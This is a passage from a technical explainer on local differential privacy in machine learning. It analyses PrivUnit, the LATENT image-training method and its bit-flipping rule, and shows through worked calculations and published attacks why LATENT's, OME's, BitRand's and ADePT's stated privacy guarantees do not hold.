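1. It considers the sphere of all vectors of length 1 and marks a cap around v. The cap contains every vector u whose inner product with v, the sum of the products of matching entries, is at least a threshold γ.
2. With probability p, it picks a vector at random from inside the cap. Otherwise it picks one at random from the rest of the sphere.
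3. It multiplies the chosen vector by a fixed number, 1/m, and sends the result.

The server then averages the messages. Over many draws, the vectors picked in step 2 average to m·v, where m is tiny. Step 3 scales them back up so that the estimate is unbiased, meaning right on average, but this also magnifies the noise.

The privacy calculation is short. Let q be the fraction of the sphere that lies outside the cap. PrivUnit picks each vector inside the cap p/(1 − q) times as often as a uniform draw would, and each vector outside it (1 − p)/q times as often. A given message may fall inside the cap for one person's v and outside it for another's, so the largest possible ratio of probabilities is

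[p/(1 − p)] × [q/(1 − q)],

which must not exceed e^ε.

A phone can use this allowance to raise p, which makes a pick from the cap more likely, or to raise q, which makes the cap smaller and its vectors closer to v. At ε = 8 and d = 1,000,000, the best choice is a cap covering about 0.3% of the sphere, with p ≈ 0.90. The edge of even this small cap is within a fifth of a degree of perpendicular to v, because almost all directions in a million dimensions are nearly perpendicular to any given one. The typical message therefore barely resembles the data, and the scaling factor 1/m is about 365. Averaging 60,000 messages divides this factor by √60,000 ≈ 245, which gives the noise length of 1.5.

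PrivUnit privatizes only a vector's direction. If the length matters too, as it does for gradients, the phone sends the length in a second privatized message, and the privacy budgets of the two messages add up.

### Why no local method does much better

*Local Privacy, Data Processing Inequalities, and Minimax Rates* (Duchi, Jordan and Wainwright, 2013) showed that for many problems with d unknown numbers, local privacy with ε below 1 reduces the effective sample size from n to about nε²/d. *Lower Bounds for Locally Private Estimation via Communication Complexity* (Duchi and Rogers, 2019) extended this to every ε and to any amount of back-and-forth between the server and the devices. The effective sample size becomes n·min(ε, ε², d)/d.

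The argument treats privacy as a limit on communication. A message with budget ε can carry only about min(ε, ε²) units of information about the sender's data, however long it is. If the server is estimating d unrelated numbers, that information is spread across all of them. In the million-number example with ε = 8, the effective sample size for 60,000 people is about 60,000 × 8/1,000,000 = 0.48, ignoring constants. The same limit holds for local guarantees that allow a sufficiently small δ.

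A bound that ignores constants leaves open whether a better design could cut the error by a factor of ten, say. Asi and colleagues rule this out for one-round methods with unbiased estimates. They prove that PrivUnit, with the best p and γ, has the smallest worst-case squared error of them all. The proof narrows down what an optimal method can look like:

- Rotating each vector at random before randomising it, and rotating the message back afterwards, never increases the worst-case error. The best method can therefore treat all directions alike.
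- The best method can also send messages of a single fixed length.
- The privacy condition then limits the probabilities of different messages to a range whose top is e^ε times its bottom. Finding the best probabilities is a linear programme, an optimisation whose solutions lie at the extremes of the constraints, so the best method uses only the highest and lowest values.
- The high value does the most good on the messages closest to v. Those messages form a cap, and the method is PrivUnit.

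A biased or multi-round method might still beat PrivUnit by a constant factor, but its worst-case error must have the same dependence on d and ε.

Raising ε is therefore the most direct way to cut the noise, and Bhowmick and colleagues argue that large values are acceptable against a "curious onlooker", such as an employee who can read the messages but knows little about the person behind them. As with the choice among thousands of emoji, an attacker who starts with many possibilities can remain unlikely to identify the right one even when ε is large. If an attacker wants a rough, 100-number version of an image and starts with no idea of its direction, the chance of getting within 60 degrees of the true direction at ε = 8 is at most 0.17%. As before, this argument does not cover an attacker who has already narrowed the options to two.

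### What one upload cannot teach

A server can train indefinitely on one randomised upload from each phone without further privacy loss, because post-processing preserves differential privacy. LATENT works this way. The drawback is that what each phone reveals must be decided before the server has learned anything.

Kasiviswanathan and colleagues prove that, with a reasonable amount of data, local methods and statistical queries can learn the same classes of problems. A statistical query learner never sees individual examples and receives only approximate population averages of functions it chooses, such as the share of people who are over 60 and have a tumour.

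Parity is the classic problem that statistical queries cannot solve efficiently. Each example is a string of d bits, and its label says whether the number of ones in some secret subset of positions is odd or even. On random strings, a guess at the subset that is wrong in a single position agrees with the labels exactly half the time, the same as a guess that is wrong everywhere. Averages therefore don't show whether the learner is getting closer, and there are 2^d subsets to try. A trusted curator can learn parity privately and efficiently because it has the exact examples, but local methods need a number of people that grows exponentially with d.

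According to *Exponential Separations in Local Differential Privacy* (2019), the equivalence in the number of people needed holds when each person answers once, even if later questions depend on earlier people's answers. Protocols that question the same people repeatedly can sometimes work with exponentially fewer people, but the paper left open whether they can learn parity that way.

Several rounds of questions can help even when each person answers only once. Kasiviswanathan and colleagues built a problem called masked parity, in which one half of the examples reveals a key to the other half. With two rounds, the server can learn the key and use it to choose its later questions. With only one round, it has to choose every question without the key and needs exponentially many people. Because masked parity is artificial, this result left open the possibility that one-round protocols would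 work for the problems likely to arise in practice.

*Locally Private Learning without Interaction Requires Separation* (Daniely and Feldman, 2018) shows that local methods can need far more people to learn a task in one round than over several. Its example is the linear separator, which gives each of d yes/no features a weight and labels an example by whether the weighted sum passes a threshold. The last layer of an image classifier chooses between two classes in the same way. Methods with several rounds can learn linear separators with a manageable number of people, but any one-round local method needs a number that grows exponentially with d, even to do slightly better than guessing. The bound has e^ε in the denominator, so when d is large, the method still needs too many people after a moderate increase in ε.

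The difficulty depends on the margin, which is how far the examples lie from the dividing line once the features are on a common scale. Some separators over yes/no features have exponentially small margins, and one-shot protocols cannot learn these. Interactive gradient descent avoids the problem because the server asks users in each round how to improve the current line. A one-shot server can run gradient descent on the messages it already has, but those messages may not contain the information needed for each update.

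Querying people in rounds makes each round noisier, because the server must either split the people into groups, one for each round, or split each person's privacy budget across the rounds.

### What the worst case leaves open

These lower bounds apply to the hardest problem of each kind. There are three reasons to think that training an image classifier may be much easier, though each has a limit.

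Neighbouring pixels in an image are usually similar, and Duchi and Rogers say that their bounds depend on the unknown quantities being independent. Faster learning is possible when entries are correlated, but local methods are bad at taking advantage of easy data. Bhowmick and colleagues explain that the noise has to hide the largest value anyone could hold, even if almost everyone's value is small. A phone whose data would barely change the average therefore still has to send a message as noisy as everyone else's.

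The second reason is that a device can send fewer numbers. Features from a pretrained network can consist of only 1,000 numbers, and sending 1,000 instead of a million makes the local noise about 32 times shorter, with a length of 0.05 at ε = 8. If the server needs a separate average for each of ten equal classes, each average covers 6,000 people and the noise is √10 times longer, about 0.15 at ε = 8 and 2 at ε = 0.5.

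A classifier that computes ten scores as weighted sums of 1,000 features also responds to at most ten directions in its input, so noise in the other directions does not change the scores. *Jacobian-Guided Anisotropic Noise Reshaping for Enhancing Representation Utility under Local Differential Privacy* (Ha, Schlegel and colleagues, 2026) uses a public model to find the directions that matter and shift noise away from them. At ε = 7.5, this raised accuracy by about 20 percentage points for versions of PrivUnit on artificially brightened CIFAR-10 images. The gain requires a good public model, and the privacy budget is well above the 0.5 at which LATENT reported its results.

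Public data may also help overcome the one-shot limit. Daniely and Feldman prove that one round of local messages is enough if the learner knows how the inputs are distributed and the classes have a large margin. Pretraining on public images can come close to meeting both conditions, since it gives the server information about how images are distributed and tends to produce features that separate the classes widely. But the theorem assumes exact knowledge of the distribution, which public photographs cannot provide for private medical scans. It also guarantees only that the number of people needed grows polynomially with the inverse of the margin and of ε, and that number could still be far larger than 60,000.

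## How does the 2019 LATENT method train on randomised features?

LATENT trains an image classifier on one randomised upload per image, without public data. Arachchige, Bertok and colleagues (2019) report in *Local Differential Privacy for Deep Learning* that at ε = 0.5 it classifies 96% of handwritten digits and 91% of CIFAR-10 photographs correctly. These figures are surprising given the known limits on local methods. At that ε, with 60,000 people and 1,000 features per image, the server's average for each of ten classes would be mostly noise, and LATENT sends 9,216 features.

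LATENT splits a convolutional network in two. The data owner's device runs the convolutional layers and then a randomiser, and the server runs the fully connected layers. Only the server's layers are trained. The convolutional filters keep their initial values, which are normally random. All devices need the same filters, because otherwise the hundredth feature would mean different things on different devices. A random filter still responds more strongly to some patterns than to others, so its output preserves much of the image's structure, but it isn't tuned to detect the strokes of a digit or the outline of a cat.

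Arachchige and colleagues also suggest two other arrangements. A trusted curator could run all the parts on one machine. In a network of small sensors, a nearby server could randomise the features as a network service, but people would then have to trust the server's operator with their unrandomised features.

### From a handwritten 7 to 92,160 bits

Suppose a phone holds one MNIST image, a handwritten 7 of 28 by 28 pixels. The phone slides 32 small filters across the image, then 64 more across the results, and keeps only the largest value in each 2 by 2 block. This leaves 64 grids of 12 by 12 numbers, or 9,216 features, almost twelve times as many as the image's 784 pixels. Arachchige and colleagues nevertheless call this output dimension-reduced and count the reduction as extra privacy, even before any randomising.

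The phone then normalises the features by subtracting their mean and dividing by their standard deviation, which puts most of them between −3 and 3. It writes each feature in ten bits: one for the sign, four for the whole number and five for the fraction. A feature of 1.41 becomes 0 0001 01101, which stands for 1 + 1/4 + 1/8 + 1/32, or about 1.406. The phone joins all the codes into one string of 92,160 bits, flips some of the bits at random and uploads the result.

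The server receives one randomised string per image and trains the fully connected layers on these strings. It also needs each image's label, which LATENT does not randomise. Anyone who deploys the method must therefore treat the labels as public or protect them separately.

### Why ordinary randomised response fails here

Arachchige and colleagues join the features into one string so that each feature does not need its own privacy budget. If the phone used ε = 0.5 for each of the 9,216 features, the total would be 4,608. But joining them does not remove the need for noise, because two images can differ in all 92,160 bits of the string. Ordinary randomised response has to divide the budget among all the bits, as in the example of the 784 pixels. At ε = 0.5, the phone would then report each bit truthfully with probability 0.5000014.

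The server would learn almost nothing from such a string. Even if one bit were 1 in every picture of a 7 and 0 in every picture of a 1, the average report for that bit would be only 0.0000027 higher for the 7s. The server would need about 34 billion pictures of each digit to reduce the random error in its averages to the size of this gap, and MNIST has about 6,000 of each.

In *Towards Differentially Private Text Representations*, Lyu, Li and colleagues (2020) trained classifiers to tell positive reviews from negative ones, using word features encoded as bits and randomised at ε = 1. With randomised response, the classifiers were right 55% of the time on film reviews, 46% on Amazon reviews and 48% on Yelp reviews, which is about as accurate as random guessing.

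### Utility enhancing randomization

Arachchige and colleagues started from an existing method called optimised unary encoding, which was designed for questions where a person picks one option from a long list. The encoded answer has a single 1 among many zeros. The method reports the 1 truthfully only half the time and uses the whole privacy budget to keep zeros from being flipped to ones, since false ones would otherwise swamp the true answers.

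LATENT's strings contain many ones, so its randomization needs to preserve ones as well as zeros. LATENT uses utility enhancing randomization (UER), in which a coefficient α sets how often bits stay unchanged and the rules differ for even and odd positions in the string. The table gives the chance that the phone sends a bit unchanged.

| Position | True bit | Chance of sending it unchanged | At α = 7, ε = 0.5 |
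|---|---|---|---|
| Even | 1 | α/(1 + α) | 87.5% |
| Even | 0 | αe^(ε/92,160) / (1 + αe^(ε/92,160)) | 87.5% |
| Odd | 1 | 1/(1 + α³) | 0.3% |
| Odd | 0 | αe^(ε/92,160) / (1 + αe^(ε/92,160)) | 87.5% |

Seven out of eight bits in even positions arrive unchanged, while the phone turns almost every 1 in an odd position into a 0. The paper's proof that the string satisfies ε-local differential privacy uses the cube in the third row to cancel the factors of α, but the privacy definition does not allow this step.

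The ten bits for the feature of 1.41 have ones in positions 4, 6, 7 and 9, counting from the left and starting at 0. The ones in positions 4 and 6 will probably survive, and those in positions 7 and 9 almost certainly won't. The most likely message is 0 0001 01000, which stands for 1.25, and the phone sends it about 34% of the time. Under ordinary randomised response at ε = 0.5, every possible ten-bit message would have a chance of about 1 in 1,024, whatever the feature was.

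A classifier can cope with one wrong bit in eight because images are repetitive. Neighbouring features come from overlapping patches, and 64 filters are applied to each patch. If eleven even-position bits reflected the same fact about the picture, a majority vote among them would be wrong about one time in a thousand. The odd positions also help. A 1 there is 43 times as likely to come from a true 0 as from a true 1, so the network can learn to treat it as evidence for a 0.

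With α = 1, all the probabilities are close to one half, so the network has almost nothing to learn from. Arachchige and colleagues tried several values and set α to 7, the lowest at which their networks trained reliably.

### The experiments

For MNIST, the non-private baseline was an ordinary network with the same layout, but its convolutional layers were trained. It reached 98.16% accuracy on the 10,000 test images.

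For CIFAR-10, the baseline had four convolutional layers, which produced 2,304 features for each 32 by 32 pixel photograph, and it reached 78.75% accuracy. For LATENT, the researchers enlarged the photographs to 56 by 56 pixels, which raised the number of features to 9,216. This added no new information, because the extra pixels are calculated from the existing ones. The researchers again used ten bits per feature, this time with two for the whole number and seven for the fraction.

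The network still overfitted, doing much better on its training images than on new ones. To reduce this, the researchers made 150,000 altered copies of the 50,000 training photographs by shifting them by up to a tenth of their width or height, rotating them by up to ten degrees and flipping some of them left to right. In a real deployment the server could not rotate a randomised string, so each device would have to make the copies itself. If a device sent four versions of a photograph at ε = 0.5 each, the photograph's total privacy budget would be 2 under composition.

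They also tuned the server's network without randomisation, trying different numbers of neurons, batch sizes, activation functions, training lengths and optimisers. They compared the settings by tenfold cross-validation, which trains on nine tenths of the data and tests on the rest, ten times over. A server that never receives unrandomised features could not do this and would have to tune on the randomised strings or on public images.

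The next table gives the test accuracies that they report, beside the DP-SGD results from Abadi and colleagues that they chose for comparison.

| Dataset | No privacy | DP-SGD, ε = 2 | DP-SGD, ε = 0.5 | LATENT, ε = 2 | LATENT, ε = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 98.16% | 95% | 90% | 95.67% | 96.37% |
| CIFAR-10 | 78.75% | 67% | not reported | 91.34% | 91.47% |

LATENT is more accurate than DP-SGD in every comparison, even though DP-SGD relies on a trusted curator. DP-SGD has improved a great deal since 2016 but is still behind. On CIFAR-10, LATENT's accuracy at ε = 0.5 is ten points higher than DeepMind's best result without public data, which used ε = 8.

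### Why accuracy barely changes with ε

Cutting the privacy budget ε from 2 to 0.5 did not reduce LATENT's accuracy on either dataset. Accuracy rose by less than a point, probably because of random variation between runs. When Arachchige and colleagues plotted accuracy against ε for values up to 10, the line was almost flat.

By contrast, local methods normally become much noisier as ε falls. With PrivUnit, when 60,000 people each send a million numbers, the noise vector is about 13 times as long at ε = 0.5 as at ε = 8.

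Arachchige and colleagues explain that ε has little effect because the string is so long. In the table of probabilities, the survival rates for ones do not depend on ε. The rate for zeros depends on it only through ε/92,160, so it rises from 87.50006% at ε = 0.5 to 87.5012% at ε = 10. Reaching 88.5% would require an ε of about 8,700. The noise therefore depends almost entirely on α, which they held at 7 throughout.

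The LATENT paper presents this as an advantage, because it allows a very small ε without losing accuracy. But "ε = 0.5" then doesn't indicate how much noise the network had to tolerate, because any budget between 0.5 and 10 would have produced practically the same strings.

Lyu and colleagues applied the same bit-flipping rule to text under the name *optimized multiple encoding*, writing λ for α, and varied ε and λ separately. One of their tasks was to sort queries into seven types of request. Without privacy, their classifier was right 94.17% of the time. With λ fixed at 100, its accuracy was 91.28% at ε = 0.5 and 91.87% at ε = 10. With ε fixed at 1, accuracy depended heavily on λ:

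| λ | Accuracy at ε = 1 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 13.00% |
| 10 | 85.43% |
| 50 | 90.57% |
| 100 | 91.35% |

Random guessing among seven types would be right about 14% of the time. At λ = 100, the phone sends 99% of the bits in even positions unchanged, so it isn't surprising that the classifier does nearly as well as without privacy.

Nguyen, Lai and colleagues (2023), in *Active Membership Inference Attack under Local Differential Privacy in Federated Learning*, also found that accuracy changed little for ε between 1 and 10, this time on images. They tested Lyu and colleagues' rule, which they describe as similar to UER, on 512 features per image from a pretrained network, using CIFAR-10, ten ImageNet classes and photographs of celebrities. On the same features, they also tested BitRand, a bit-flipping method in which ε does affect the noise. Its accuracy was acceptable from ε = 5 upwards and very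 poor at 1 or 2.

### Why the private network beat the non-private one

On CIFAR-10, LATENT at ε = 0.5 was almost 13 points more accurate than the non-private baseline. Randomising data destroys information, so noise alone is unlikely to have caused such a large gain. Arachchige and colleagues attribute the gain to the larger feature space that their encoding creates and to the augmented images.

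The larger feature space could plausibly help the network, because the encoding makes some patterns easier to use even though it adds no information. A neuron that receives a feature as a single number gives it one weight, so its input rises or falls steadily as the feature grows. If the neuron instead receives ten separate bits, it can weight each one differently, and so respond to a feature that lies between 1 and 2 but not to one that lies above 2. It also has ten times as many weights to adjust.

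Lyu and colleagues suggest the same explanation for their own results on Amazon reviews, where their private classifier reached 72.50% at ε = 10, compared with 67.50% without privacy. They add that the noise may prevent overfitting, much as dropout does by switching off random neurons during training. But their private classifier did worse than the non-private one on the film reviews and the seven types of request at every privacy budget they tried.

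The comparison on CIFAR-10 is also unfair to the baseline, which was trained on the original small photographs without the 150,000 extra copies. A better baseline is the network that Arachchige and colleagues trained on the enlarged and augmented photographs without randomisation, which scored about 95% on the test images. Compared with this network, randomising the bits lowered LATENT's accuracy by between three and four percentage points.

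That 95% is hard to explain. The network that reached it had untrained filters, while the baseline, whose filters were trained on the photographs, reached only 78.75%. The enlargement added no information, so the augmentation, encoding and tuning would together have to add 16 points and also make up for the random filters. Arachchige and colleagues did not report the effect of each change separately. Training the baseline on the augmented photographs, for instance, would have shown how much of the gain augmentation could produce without LATENT.

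### Has anyone replicated the results?

No one seems to have published an independent replication of LATENT's CIFAR-10 experiment with untrained filters. Tests by Lyu et al. and Nguyen et al. support the claim that accuracy barely depends on ε, but both used features from pretrained models, which are much easier to classify. The survey *Local Privacy-preserving Mechanisms and Applications in Machine Learning* (2024) lists LATENT as complying with local differential privacy but does not test it.

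The closest thing to a second attempt is *Local Differential Privacy for Federated Learning* (Chamikara, Liu and colleagues, 2022), a follow-up from much of the same team. It presents a version for institutions such as hospitals and banks. Each institution trains a full convolutional network on its own data and uses the trained filters to compute features. It then encodes each feature in ten bits and randomises the bits with a rule nearly identical to LATENT's, at ε = 0.5 and α = 10. The institutions train the fully connected layers together by federated learning, sending only those layers' weights to the server.

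The researchers tested this on Fashion-MNIST, small greyscale pictures of clothing, with 6,000 images at each of ten institutions. After 80 rounds the shared network reached about 81% accuracy, compared with about 90% without privacy and about 80% for DP-SGD. The nine-point loss from the non-private result is more than twice LATENT's loss from randomisation on CIFAR-10, even though clothing is easier to classify, the filters had learned from the data and the higher α left more of the even-position bits intact. Part of the loss may come from the federated set-up, in which each institution trained its own filters, so the same position in the string could stand for different patterns at different institutions.

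## Does LATENT's privacy guarantee hold?

LATENT's privacy guarantee does not hold. Utility enhancing randomization (UER), the rule that LATENT uses to flip bits, violates local differential privacy at ε = 0.5 whenever two inputs differ in even one bit. The reported accuracy of 91 to 96% may be a fair measurement, but the network learned from lightly randomized features, so this accuracy does not show what local training can achieve at ε = 0.5.

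### One bit is enough

At ε = 0.5, no message may be more than 1.65 times as likely under one input as under another. The table applies this test to a single bit at α = 7, the setting Arachchige and colleagues used for their results.

| Position | Server receives | Chance if the true bit is 1 | Chance if the true bit is 0 | Ratio | Privacy loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even | 1 | 87.5% | 12.5% | 7 | 1.95 |
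| Even | 0 | 12.5% | 87.5% | 7 | 1.95 |
| Odd | 1 | 0.29% | 12.5% | 43 | 3.76 |
| Odd | 0 | 99.71% | 87.5% | 1.14 | 0.13 |

The privacy loss is the natural logarithm of the ratio, so a guarantee of ε = 0.5 requires it to be at most 0.5 for every message. Three of the four rows exceed that limit. If 0 and 1 are equally likely before the server receives a bit, receiving a 1 in an even position raises the probability that the true bit is 1 to 87.5%. Receiving a 1 in an odd position raises the probability that the true bit is 0 to 97.7%. Under a guarantee of ε = 0.5, neither probability could exceed 62%.

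Inputs this close together are easy to find. In LATENT's ten-bit code, the features 1.00 and 1.50 differ only in the bit for a half, and 1.00 and 1.25 differ only in the bit for a quarter. These two bits are adjacent, so one is in an even position and the other in an odd one.

### The loss over a whole image

The phone flips each bit independently, so the probability ratios for different bits multiply and their privacy losses add up. To keep the total within 0.5, the loss per bit could average at most 0.0000054 across the 92,160 bits. The loss for an even bit is about 360,000 times that.

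The worst case is a pair of inputs that differ in every bit, with a message that is as revealing as possible at each position. Half of the positions are even and lose ln 7 each, and half are odd and lose ln 43 each:

46,080 × (1.95 + 3.76) ≈ 263,000.

LATENT's guarantee therefore holds only for an ε of about 263,000. For any α above 1, each even bit adds ln α to the privacy loss and each odd bit adds ln(α² − α + 1), apart from a tiny term that depends on the nominal ε. Raising the nominal ε from 0.5 to 10 leaves the total at about 263,000, because α determines the privacy loss as well as the accuracy.

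Real images won't differ in every bit. Normalised features rarely exceed 3, for example, so the bits for 4 and 8 in the MNIST code are nearly always 0. Leaving those two bits out of each feature still gives about 210,000. The definition also covers any two possible inputs, however unusual.

Allowing a small δ would not make the guarantee hold either. It would let rare messages exceed the privacy loss limit, but here ordinary messages exceed it too. If two images differ in only 1% of their bits, and half of those bits are in even positions, the 461 differing even bits alone would produce an average privacy loss of about 670.

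An attacker needs far fewer differences than that. Suppose the server has two photographs and knows that Anna's phone holds one of them. Every phone uses the same filters, so the server can compute each photograph's bit string and compare both strings with Anna's upload at the even positions where they differ from each other. With 20 such positions, choosing the photograph that matches at more of them would be wrong about once in 34,000 attempts.

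Lowering α can restore the guarantee, but it also brings back the noise LATENT was meant to avoid. At ε = 0.5 and 92,160 bits, α could be at most about 1.000005. Each bit would then keep its true value with a probability of about 0.5000014, the same as under ordinary randomised response.

### Where the proof goes wrong

Arachchige and colleagues adapted their proof from unary encoding, in which each answer is a string with a single 1 among zeros. Two different answers therefore differ in exactly two positions. The message that best tells them apart matches the first answer at both positions, with a 1 where the first answer has its 1 and a 0 where the second has its 1.

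Their proof for UER assumes that this still holds for a string with many ones. It considers a message identical to one input and calculates how much more likely that input is to produce it than the other input is. In even positions, the factors of α multiply to α² for each pair of a 1 and a 0. In odd positions, they multiply to α⁻², because the cube in UER's formula makes a 1 very unlikely to stay a 1. The α² and α⁻² cancel, leaving only e^ε.

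The cancellation is correct for that message, but the definition limits the probability ratio for every message. In odd positions, the message that reproduces the true bits is far from the most revealing one. The next table shows this for the four-bit inputs v = 1100 and v′ = 0011. Each ratio is the probability of the received bit under v divided by its probability under v′.

| Position | Bit in v | Bit in v′ | Message in the proof | Ratio | Most revealing message | Ratio |
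|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (even) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 7 | 1 | 7 |
| 1 (odd) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1/43 | 0 | 1.14 |
| 2 (even) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 7 | 0 | 7 |
| 3 (odd) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.88 | 1 | 43 |
| All four | | | 1100 | 1 | 1001 | 2,401 |

The message 1100 reveals nothing about which input the phone held, as the proof implies. But 1001 is 2,401 times as likely under v as under v′. A phone that holds v sends 1001 often, about one time in ten, while a phone that holds v′ sends it about once in 25,000 times.

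*Privacy-Aware Compression for Federated Data Analysis* (2022) avoids this problem by applying ordinary randomised response to each bit with an equal share of the budget. The worst losses then add up to exactly ε, so the guarantee doesn't depend on losses cancelling. For a single ten-bit feature at ε = 0.5, this method would keep each bit with a probability of 51.2%, compared with 87.5% for most bits under UER. It would also use the whole budget on one of LATENT's 9,216 features.

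### An attack on the same rule

In *HoHo*, Salem and Zanella-Béguelin (2021) attacked optimized multiple encoding (OME), the version of UER that Lyu and colleagues applied to text. OME uses λ in place of α, and its proof relies on the same cancellation. The attack uses the even bits and ignores the odd ones, hence its name, which is short for "hop-on hop-off".

They first tested whether an attacker could link a known text to its randomised version. They chose 80 of 800 Yelp reviews as targets, encoded each target 100 times with fresh randomness, and mixed the results with encodings of the whole sample. The attacker scored each encoding by the share of its even bits that matched the target's unrandomised bits.

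At λ = 10 and λ = 100, the attack had an AUC of 1.0 at nominal budgets of both 0.001 and 1, meaning that the target's encodings always scored higher than those of other reviews. At λ = 1, the attack did about as well against OME as against two standard local methods.

They then tried to recover the even bits by reading them off the message. This was right for 91% of the bits at λ = 10, 99% at λ = 100, and 50% at λ = 1, which is no better than guessing. These figures match the formula, in which a bit in an even position survives with probability λ/(1 + λ). At LATENT's α = 7, the same attack should recover 87.5% of the even bits.

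They also ran DP-Sniper, a tool that searches automatically for outputs that violate a claimed privacy budget. To keep the test simple, they encoded one number between −10 and 10 instead of a whole text. At λ = 100, the tool found violations that imply an ε of about 4.6, whether the claimed budget was 0.001 or 1. That is 4.6 times the larger budget and 4,600 times the smaller one, so the factor of 4,600 mostly reflects how small the claimed ε was. At λ = 10, the measured ε was about 2.9.

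These measurements are lower bounds. By the definition, a single differing bit in an odd position alone gives a privacy loss of 9.2 at λ = 100. The replacement bound that Salem and Zanella-Béguelin derive for OME is also too low. For odd positions, they divide the chance that a 0 stays 0 by the chance that a 0 becomes 1, but the definition compares the chances of the same message from two different inputs. The mistake doesn't affect their attacks, which don't use the bound.

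At λ = 1, DP-Sniper found no violation, and checking the definition confirms that the guarantee holds. The true worst-case loss is only about half the nominal ε. But the accuracy advantage disappears. Lyu and colleagues' classifier labelled 66.73% of Yelp reviews correctly at λ = 100 but only 42.50% at λ = 1, which is worse than the roughly 50% expected from random guessing. Arachchige and colleagues' image networks also did not train reliably below α = 7. Neither paper reports a setting that combines a valid small budget with useful accuracy.

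Salem and Zanella-Béguelin attacked text encodings, so their experiments don't show how much of a photograph an attacker could rebuild from a LATENT upload. Rebuilding one would also require converting feature bits back to pixels. But an attacker who can't do that would still break local differential privacy by telling two candidate photographs apart more reliably than the guarantee allows.

### What the stated budget leaves out

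Even if a valid randomiser replaced UER, the training procedure that Arachchige and colleagues describe would use information from people's data that their ε = 0.5 does not cover.

LATENT's most serious omission is that it does not randomise the labels. If the label itself needs protecting, such as whether a scan shows a tumour, the combined upload has no finite ε. Randomising ten-class labels with a separate privacy budget of 0.5 would make 85% of them wrong.

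The augmented copies are a smaller problem. They would raise the privacy budget for each CIFAR-10 photograph from ε = 0.5 to ε = 2, but Arachchige and colleagues report ε = 0.5.

The normalisation step may leak private information. Arachchige and colleagues normalise the feature vector by its mean and standard deviation but do not say clearly whether these come from one image or the whole dataset. If each phone uses only its own image, the step does not weaken the privacy guarantee, because it happens before the randomisation. Computing these statistics over the whole dataset would require people to share something about their raw features, which would need its own privacy budget. The same applies to the number of bits in the code, which depends on an initial estimate of how large the features can get.

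Finally, the stated budget leaves out the privacy loss from tuning on unrandomised features. Arachchige and colleagues list values for the number of neurons, the batch size and other settings that allow 972 combinations for MNIST and 729 for CIFAR-10. The chosen settings depend on the raw data, so a full accounting would include this loss. A handful of settings probably reveals very little about any one person, so this matters much less than the labels or the randomiser.

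### No correction, and the same rule again

Arachchige and colleagues do not appear to have published a correction or a reply. *HoHo* criticises only OME, without mentioning LATENT, so someone who knew only the LATENT paper could easily have missed the criticism. In 2023, Nguyen and colleagues pointed out that the two rules are similar but still described both as preserving local differential privacy.

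The year after the attack, Chamikara and colleagues used nearly the same rule in LDPFL, their version of LATENT for federated learning between hospitals or banks. Their proof counts the positions more carefully than LATENT's, but it depends on the same cancellation between even and odd bits. They ran LDPFL at α = 10, where each differing bit adds 2.30 to the privacy loss in an even position and 4.51 in an odd one. Their strings are shorter than LATENT's, at 11,520 bits for Fashion-MNIST and 20,480 for CIFAR-10. The worst-case privacy losses are therefore about 39,000 and 70,000, compared with the claimed ε of 0.5.

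LDPFL is harder to attack from the server, because the randomised strings stay inside each institution and the server receives only network weights trained on them. But it has a privacy gap that LATENT doesn't have. Each hospital trains its convolutional filters on raw images without noise, so one patient's scan can slightly change the features of every other patient's scan. Even with a valid randomiser, a guarantee that accounts only for the string from that patient's own scan does not cover this effect.

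BitRand, the bit-flipping method that Nguyen and colleagues tested alongside OME, has a different formula and fails for a different reason. As they restate it, BitRand is more likely to keep the bits that matter most, such as the sign. Bit i of an l-bit feature, counting from 0, is kept unchanged with probability 1/(1 + αe^(iε/l)), whether it is a 0 or a 1, so the privacy loss for that bit is the absolute value of ln α + iε/l.

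The rule limits how large α can be but otherwise requires only that it be greater than zero. An α close to zero would leave almost every bit unchanged, so ε could not be small. Even the largest α the rule allows does not come close to meeting the claimed budget. The table gives results for 512 features, the number in Nguyen and colleagues' image tests, with ten bits per feature.

| Nominal ε | Largest α allowed | Chance that the sign bit survives | Worst-case loss for one feature | Worst-case loss for all 512 |
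|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.42 | 71% | 4.3 | about 2,200 |
| 5 | 0.02 | 98% | 18 | about 9,200 |

BitRand looks like a normal local method because, unlike UER, it adds more noise as ε falls, but the noise is far too small for the stated budget. Nguyen, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretically Unmasking Inference Attacks Against LDP-Protected Clients in Federated Vision Models*, still treat it as locally private when they measure how well a dishonest server can attack protected data. A successful attack on BitRand at a nominal ε of 5 is therefore weak evidence about what attackers can do against a mechanism that actually satisfies ε = 5.

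### A similar error in ADePT

ADePT, another local method, also fails to meet its claimed privacy guarantee, as LATENT and OME do. Published by researchers at Amazon Alexa in 2021, it rewrites a sentence to hide who said it. It turns the sentence into a vector of n numbers, scales the vector down if its norm exceeds C, adds Laplace noise and turns the result back into text. Habernal (2021), in *When differential privacy meets NLP*, proved that ADePT does not satisfy differential privacy at the stated budget.

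ADePT underestimates the sensitivity. It limits the straight-line length of each list to C, so two lists can be at most 2C apart, and it sets its noise for a sensitivity of 2C. But Laplace noise has to cover the sum of the absolute changes in all the entries, which can be as large as 2C√n for a list of n numbers. With two numbers per sentence, the lists (2C/3, 2C/3) and (−2C/3, −2C/3) both fit within the length limit, yet their entries differ by a total of 8C/3. The real privacy budget for that pair is a third higher than the claimed one.

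The gap grows with the length of the list. ADePT's developers did not state the length, but Habernal estimates that typical lengths of 32 to 1,024 would make the true sensitivity about 6 to 32 times as high as claimed. A claimed ε of 0.5 would then be between about 3 and 16. He also simulated 10,000 lists and found that, with 32 numbers each, almost every pair was further apart than the claimed sensitivity allowed. He wrote to ADePT's developers several times to check that he had read their formula correctly, but received no answer.

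ADePT is easier to repair than LATENT. Its developers could limit the sum of the absolute values of each vector's n entries instead of the vector's Euclidean length, or they could add √n times as much noise. Habernal expects either change to make the rewritten text less useful, so the published accuracy would not apply to a corrected version. Correcting LATENT would require so much noise that the server could learn almost nothing from 60,000 images.

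## What do other ways of randomising images and features achieve?

Local methods with high reported accuracy usually protect less than a whole image. Some give every pixel its own privacy budget, and others randomise the label but send the image unprotected. When one small ε covers a whole photograph, accuracy stays close to chance, even if the device starts with a good public network.

### A budget for every pixel

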